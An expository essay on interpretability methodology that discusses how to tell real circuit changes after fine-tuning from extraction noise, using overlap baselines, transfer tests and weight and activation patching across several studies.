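Makou and colleagues did this on a task whose rule stays the same whatever words it contains. The prompt has five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth word. The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the Pythia models' training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands in their natural proportions. They used ACDC to extract three circuits for each condition, with fresh prompts for each circuit. Repeating this for five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters produced 75 circuits.

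The circuits seemed to depend on word frequency. Two circuits from the same frequency band shared more edges on average than two from different bands, and this difference was small but statistically reliable in all five models. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Someone who had extracted only one circuit for rare words and one for common words would have seen an overlap of about 0.37, and might have concluded that the model copies the two kinds of word by different mechanisms.

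The researchers then ran each circuit on the other bands' prompts. In the four models that do the task well, circuits averaged 88 to 96 per cent accuracy on their own band and 86 to 95 per cent on the others.

The results behind these averages are lopsided. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were right on 92.1 per cent of prompts with common words, but circuits for common words were right on only 71.7 per cent of prompts with rarer words. Calling the circuits "interchangeable" therefore slightly overstates the result. However, the rare-word circuits had more edges, and a more complete circuit should do better on all prompts. A circuit is specialised only if it does better on its own frequency band than its general quality and the band's difficulty would predict. Averaging cancels out both factors and leaves an own-band advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points.

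Results from a second task, making a verb agree with its subject, support this explanation. In that task, circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger, and the lopsidedness was reversed in four of the five models.

Most of the accuracy comes from edges shared by most of the conditions. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were almost as accurate alone as a full circuit. Requiring an edge to appear in all five was too strict, and in the largest model the edges that qualified kept only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy. This would be expected if several edges can do the same job and each extraction keeps an arbitrary selection of them. The edges that appeared in only one condition look like noise. They had no accuracy on their own, and only 1 to 2 per cent of them turned up in all three extractions for that condition.

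Makou and colleagues also report a figure called transfer efficiency. They added a band's own edges to the strict core and compared the gains:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the circuit's own band

In the largest model, adding edges to the strict core raised accuracy by 75.6 points on a circuit's own band and 73.3 points on the others, a transfer efficiency of 0.97. In every model, the gain equals the gap between the strict core and the full circuit, so the added edges seem to have been everything outside the core. Many of those edges belonged to several bands' circuits and would be expected to help on several bands, so this result is weaker evidence than the accuracy of whole circuits on other bands.

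Another good piece of evidence comes from an experiment that doesn't use the circuits. The researchers replaced the residual stream at the end of one prompt with the stream from a prompt whose words came from another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the transplanted stream at least 94 per cent of the time, and whether the two bands matched made almost no difference.

### A case where the mechanisms did differ

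The test would also have found no different mechanisms here if it were unable to detect them. To check that it could, Makou and colleagues built a task with two known procedures and a cue at the start of the prompt that indicated which one to use. With one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy the token after it. With the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it had memorised in training.

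Seven of ten small transformers learned both procedures. In six of those, ablation confirmed that the procedures used different components: removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not recall, and removing the MLP blocks after the first layer did the reverse. The researchers then extracted circuits from these six models as before. Circuits for the same cue overlapped by 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different cues overlapped by 0.21, compared with the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. When these circuits were run on each other's prompts, accuracy fell to 58 per cent on a choice between two answers.

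So the tests can distinguish a procedure that relies on attention from one that relies on MLP blocks. This difference is much easier to detect than most changes from fine-tuning. The same tests might miss fine-tuning that only changes which signals a few heads receive.

### Keeping edges the method did not choose

Many studies score a circuit by its components. If the method selects one of the 200 edges that leave a head, the researchers keep all 200. Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation and compare it with edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected edges.

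The strict core of Pythia-1.4B was about 12 per cent accurate when scored by edges. Scoring it by components raised its accuracy by 85 percentage points, enough to make a fragment look like an almost complete explanation. In the smallest model, the increase was 22 points. These figures apply only to the core, since the score of a full circuit that is already 88 per cent accurate can't rise nearly as much.

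This limits what some of the evidence about fine-tuning can prove. When Prakash and colleagues ran Llama-7B's circuit in its fine-tuned versions, they kept whole attention heads and all the MLP blocks. Any new connections between those components stayed in place, so the test couldn't rule out rewiring.

Edge-level scoring can mislead in the other direction. EAP-IG ranks edges separately, so it can keep the start and end of a chain but drop a link in the middle. When Makou and colleagues gave EAP-IG circuits the same number of edges as ACDC's, the EAP-IG circuits kept only 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy in the four larger models. Such a circuit would also fail in a fine-tuned model, but that failure would not be evidence about the effects of fine-tuning. Researchers should first check that a circuit works in the model it came from.

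### Do rival circuits compute the same thing?

Makou and colleagues found that two circuits were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93 per cent of prompts in the four larger models. Mahale presents his kappa of 0.015 as an answer to this finding. It means that his circuits hardly agreed beyond chance on which prompts they got right.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Makou and colleagues did not correct their figure for chance. Two circuits that are each 92 per cent accurate, with unrelated errors, would still agree on 0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.85 of the prompts. At the average accuracies in this study, 88 to 96 per cent, chance agreement would be about 79 to 92 per cent, almost exactly the reported range, so kappa could well be close to 0 here too.

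A low kappa doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, either. When two circuits are nearly always right, their few errors may depend on which minor edges the extraction removed, even if both circuits follow the same procedure. Swapping activations is a better test because researchers change the values the model is using and predict its new answer. Makou and colleagues ran this test, but Mahale did not.

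The two studies also compared different collections of circuits. Mahale varied many settings and included circuits that were little better than guessing. Makou and colleagues changed only the prompts, and every circuit in the four larger models kept at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy. Their study is the better guide for applying one method to two models, but Mahale's gives reason for caution when comparing circuits from different papers.

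### What counts as high overlap

Researchers sometimes claim that fine-tuning left a circuit unchanged, on the evidence that most of its components are the same. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* gives a reason to be careful with this argument. It covers six tasks, from addition to school science questions, in five models. For each task, the researchers extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, then defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of those circuits.

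With attention heads and MLP blocks as units, the circuits were consistent across prompts but not specific to their tasks. In the median case, 88.6 per cent of a single prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, but ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. Neuron circuits were far less consistent and much more specific. Only 3.9 per cent of a prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, yet ablating the task's own neurons reduced accuracy by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's. Sparse autoencoder features, which the researchers tried in one model, behaved much like neurons.

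MLP blocks explain much of this. They made up 93.5 and 98.5 per cent of the circuits that EAP-IG found in the two Gemma 2 models. Each model has 234 components, of which only 26 are MLP blocks, and each prompt's circuit contained the top 10 per cent of components, or about 23. Any two tasks' circuits therefore had to share most of the MLP blocks.

The researchers also compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which uses a different backward calculation to score the components. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. If someone used one method on a base model and the other on its fine-tuned version, the choice of method could easily affect the circuits more than the fine-tuning did.

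An overlap of 0.6 between a base model's components and a fine-tuned model's might therefore be hardly higher than the overlap between two unrelated tasks in one model, so researchers need to measure both. Gupta and Gupta had a similar comparison in their related memory task, which used none of the same heads. Neurons present the opposite problem, because low overlap is normal even between two prompts for the same task.

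### A worked comparison

Suppose researchers extract a circuit of 1,000 edges from a base model and another of 1,000 edges from its fine-tuned version. The circuits share 600 of their 1,400 distinct edges, an overlap of 0.43. The fine-tuned circuit lacks 400 of the base circuit's edges and has 400 new ones, so the change rate is 800 / 1,000, or 80 per cent, which looks like extensive rewiring.

They then extract a second circuit from the base model, using new prompts of the same kind. It shares 650 edges with the first, so the overlap is 650 / 1,350 = 0.48. The change rate is 70 per cent, even though the model is the same. The original change rate of 80 per cent is only 10 percentage points higher than the rate extraction noise produced by itself.

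Even those 10 points are uncertain. Another pair of extractions from the base model might share 610 edges or 690. Extractions from the fine-tuned model may also vary more than those from the base model. If two circuits from the fine-tuned model shared only 590 edges, sharing 600 with the base model would be unremarkable.

Five extractions from each model would be much better. They give 10 pairs of circuits within the base model, 10 within the fine-tuned model and 25 across the two. If fine-tuning changed the circuit, two circuits from the same model should overlap more, on average, than two from different models. To test this, the researchers can divide the ten circuits into two groups of five in all 126 possible ways and count how many divisions give a difference in overlap at least as large as the real one does. If only the real division does, p is 1/126, or about 0.008. With three extractions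 from each model there are only 10 possible divisions, so p can't be lower than 0.1.

Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. This takes a lot of compute with ACDC, which needed about 736 GPU hours to extract their 75 circuits. Their results also show why a low p-value is not enough, since the differences between their frequency bands were statistically reliable but mattered little to what the circuits could do.

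The right baseline depends on how the researchers repeat the extraction. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* tested several methods across three models and three tasks. Resampling the same prompts, with repeats allowed, gave an average overlap of 0.56, while generating new prompts gave 0.79. An overlap of 0.65 between two models would therefore look like noise against the 0.56 baseline but like a real change against the 0.79 one. Resampling with repeats probably overstates the noise, since each new sample contains only about 63 per cent of the original prompts.

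If researchers use the same prompts for both models and a method with no randomness, repeating the extraction on the base model returns an identical circuit. The measured noise is then zero, but a tiny change to the weights can still move edges near the cut-off into or out of the circuit. A better baseline here is the base model after a little training on something unrelated.

### Published edge changes

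Wang and colleagues did not report this kind of baseline in their arithmetic study. They checked stability by altering prompts, for example changing 7 + 12 to 7 + 15 or 12 + 7 to 12 − 7. Swapping the operation changes the task as well as the sample, so the result doesn't measure extraction noise alone.

Their data partly answer this, because fewer edges changed at later checkpoints. Pure noise would have stayed roughly constant, so at least some of the early change probably came from learning. Turnover between the last two checkpoints could serve as a rough estimate of the noise, though it would err on the high side because the model was still learning a little. Subtracting it from the early turnover would give a more believable estimate of the change due to learning than the overall change rate does.

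Owusu and colleagues and Pandere and colleagues both reported edge overlaps of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 between base and instruction-tuned models. Repeated extraction from a single model has given overlaps in the same range, though on other models and tasks, so we can't tell from these overlaps alone whether instruction tuning changed the circuit.

High overlap also needs a baseline. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80 for repeated extraction from models trained with reinforcement learning, just below that threshold. But picking the same number of connections at random from the available candidates gave 0.75 to 0.77. The study's checkpoint comparisons also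 used a different training run and different extraction code from the repeated extractions, so the repeated extractions can't serve as their noise baseline.

Using identical settings solves this last problem but can create others. If researchers apply the same cut-off score to both models, the circuits may have different sizes, and a circuit of 600 edges can't have an overlap above 0.6 with one of 1,000. If they fix the size at 1,000 edges, that may be enough for one model but too few for the other. Comparing the circuits at several sizes is safer. Identical prompts can also be unfair, for example when a base model can barely answer in chat format.

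### What a transfer test can prove

Transfer tests are more informative than overlap because they show whether the edges that differ affect performance. Researchers should test each model's circuit in the other model and compare the result with that model's own circuit. In the table, "works" means that the transferred circuit does about as well as the model's own.

| Base circuit in tuned model | Tuned circuit in base model | Simplest explanation | Other possible cause |
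|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The edges that differ matter little | Both circuits contain more than one mechanism |
| Works | Fails | The base model needs edges that the tuned model can do without | The base circuit is larger or better chosen |
| Fails | Works | The tuned model needs additional edges | The tuned circuit is larger or better chosen |
| Fails | Fails | The two models depend on different edges | Each circuit fits its own extraction too closely |

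Even within one model, a circuit often transfers between two variants of a task in only one direction. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, changed the wording, difficulty or subject matter of four standard tasks and tested 136 pairs of variants. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In a task that asked which object was in a given box, a Qwen model's circuit for questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

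Edge overlap would not have predicted these results well. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall was larger than the variation from resampling the test prompts. This doesn't account for extraction noise, so a second circuit extracted from the same variant might also have failed.

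They also showed how a circuit can pass a transfer test even if it combines separate mechanisms. A circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box questions, and a circuit for the box questions had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. A circuit they extracted from an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. Most of its edges were also in at least one of the separate circuits. A fine-tuned model's circuit that works in the base model may likewise contain the old mechanism alongside a new one.

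A transfer test between models also copies only the list of edges. Each model uses its own weights, so the same edges may carry different signals, as they did in Chhabra and colleagues' model after training on wrong names. A score that only measures how well the circuit matches its own model would not reveal this.

### Patching between models

Researchers can check what the components do by moving weights or activations from one model to the other. Moving weights tests what the component itself has learned, but a transplanted head still gets its inputs from the host model.

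Suppose fine-tuning has taught head A to mark requests about picking locks, and head B to turn that mark into a refusal. Copying only B's weights into the base model does nothing, because the base model doesn't produce the mark B needs. Copying only A's weights produces a mark that no later component uses. Each head looks irrelevant when tested alone, and the refusal appears only when the researchers copy both. If they had patched B's activation instead, the refusal would have appeared, and they might have attributed it to B alone.

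*Weight Patching* reports a division of this kind for instruction following. Copying weights pointed to early components as the source of the change, while copying activations helped identify middle-layer heads that collect the signal and pass it on. The researchers copied only each head's query and output weights, because heads in many models share key and value weights. They could therefore have missed changes to the shared weights.

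Because activations also depend on the computations of earlier layers, patching the whole residual stream at the last layer would reproduce the fine-tuned model's internal result for any kind of training. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) instead patches only a small part of the stream, at layer 18. It recovered 91 to 94 per cent of the fine-tuned model's performance by replacing activations along the 16 directions in which the two models differed most. In a related comparison, periodic patterns were the most readable structure in the activations, but patching along them raised accuracy only from 36.3 to 37.3 per cent, while patching along a small set of difference directions raised it to 73.0 per cent. However, we can't tell from even a successful patch which earlier layers produced the improvement.

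A patch also needs controls, since overwriting any part of a model can change its answers. The researchers behind *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* compared their patch with one along the same number of random directions. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), which patches between prompts in one model, uses two other controls that would also suit a comparison of two models:

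- Patch the same heads from a prompt that follows the same rule but has different words. Any effect that remains can't depend on the particular words.
- Patch the same number of heads from outside the circuit, at the same positions.

Random heads can be too weak a control if they come from layers that hardly affect the answer, so it is better to also match the layers. For fine-tuning, I would add a donor model given the same amount of training on something unrelated. If its activations help the base model as much as those of the real fine-tuned model, the effect isn't specific to what that model learned.

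Researchers may also have to interrupt two routes at once. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice preparing to move. When scientists briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced it in both halves, the activity did not recover in time. Evidently, either half could maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

A fine-tuned model could have the same kind of redundancy. Cutting only the old edges or only the new ones might have little effect on accuracy because the other circuit still works. If accuracy collapses only when researchers cut both, fine-tuning has probably added a second circuit without removing the first. The control cut would have to be as large as both cuts together.
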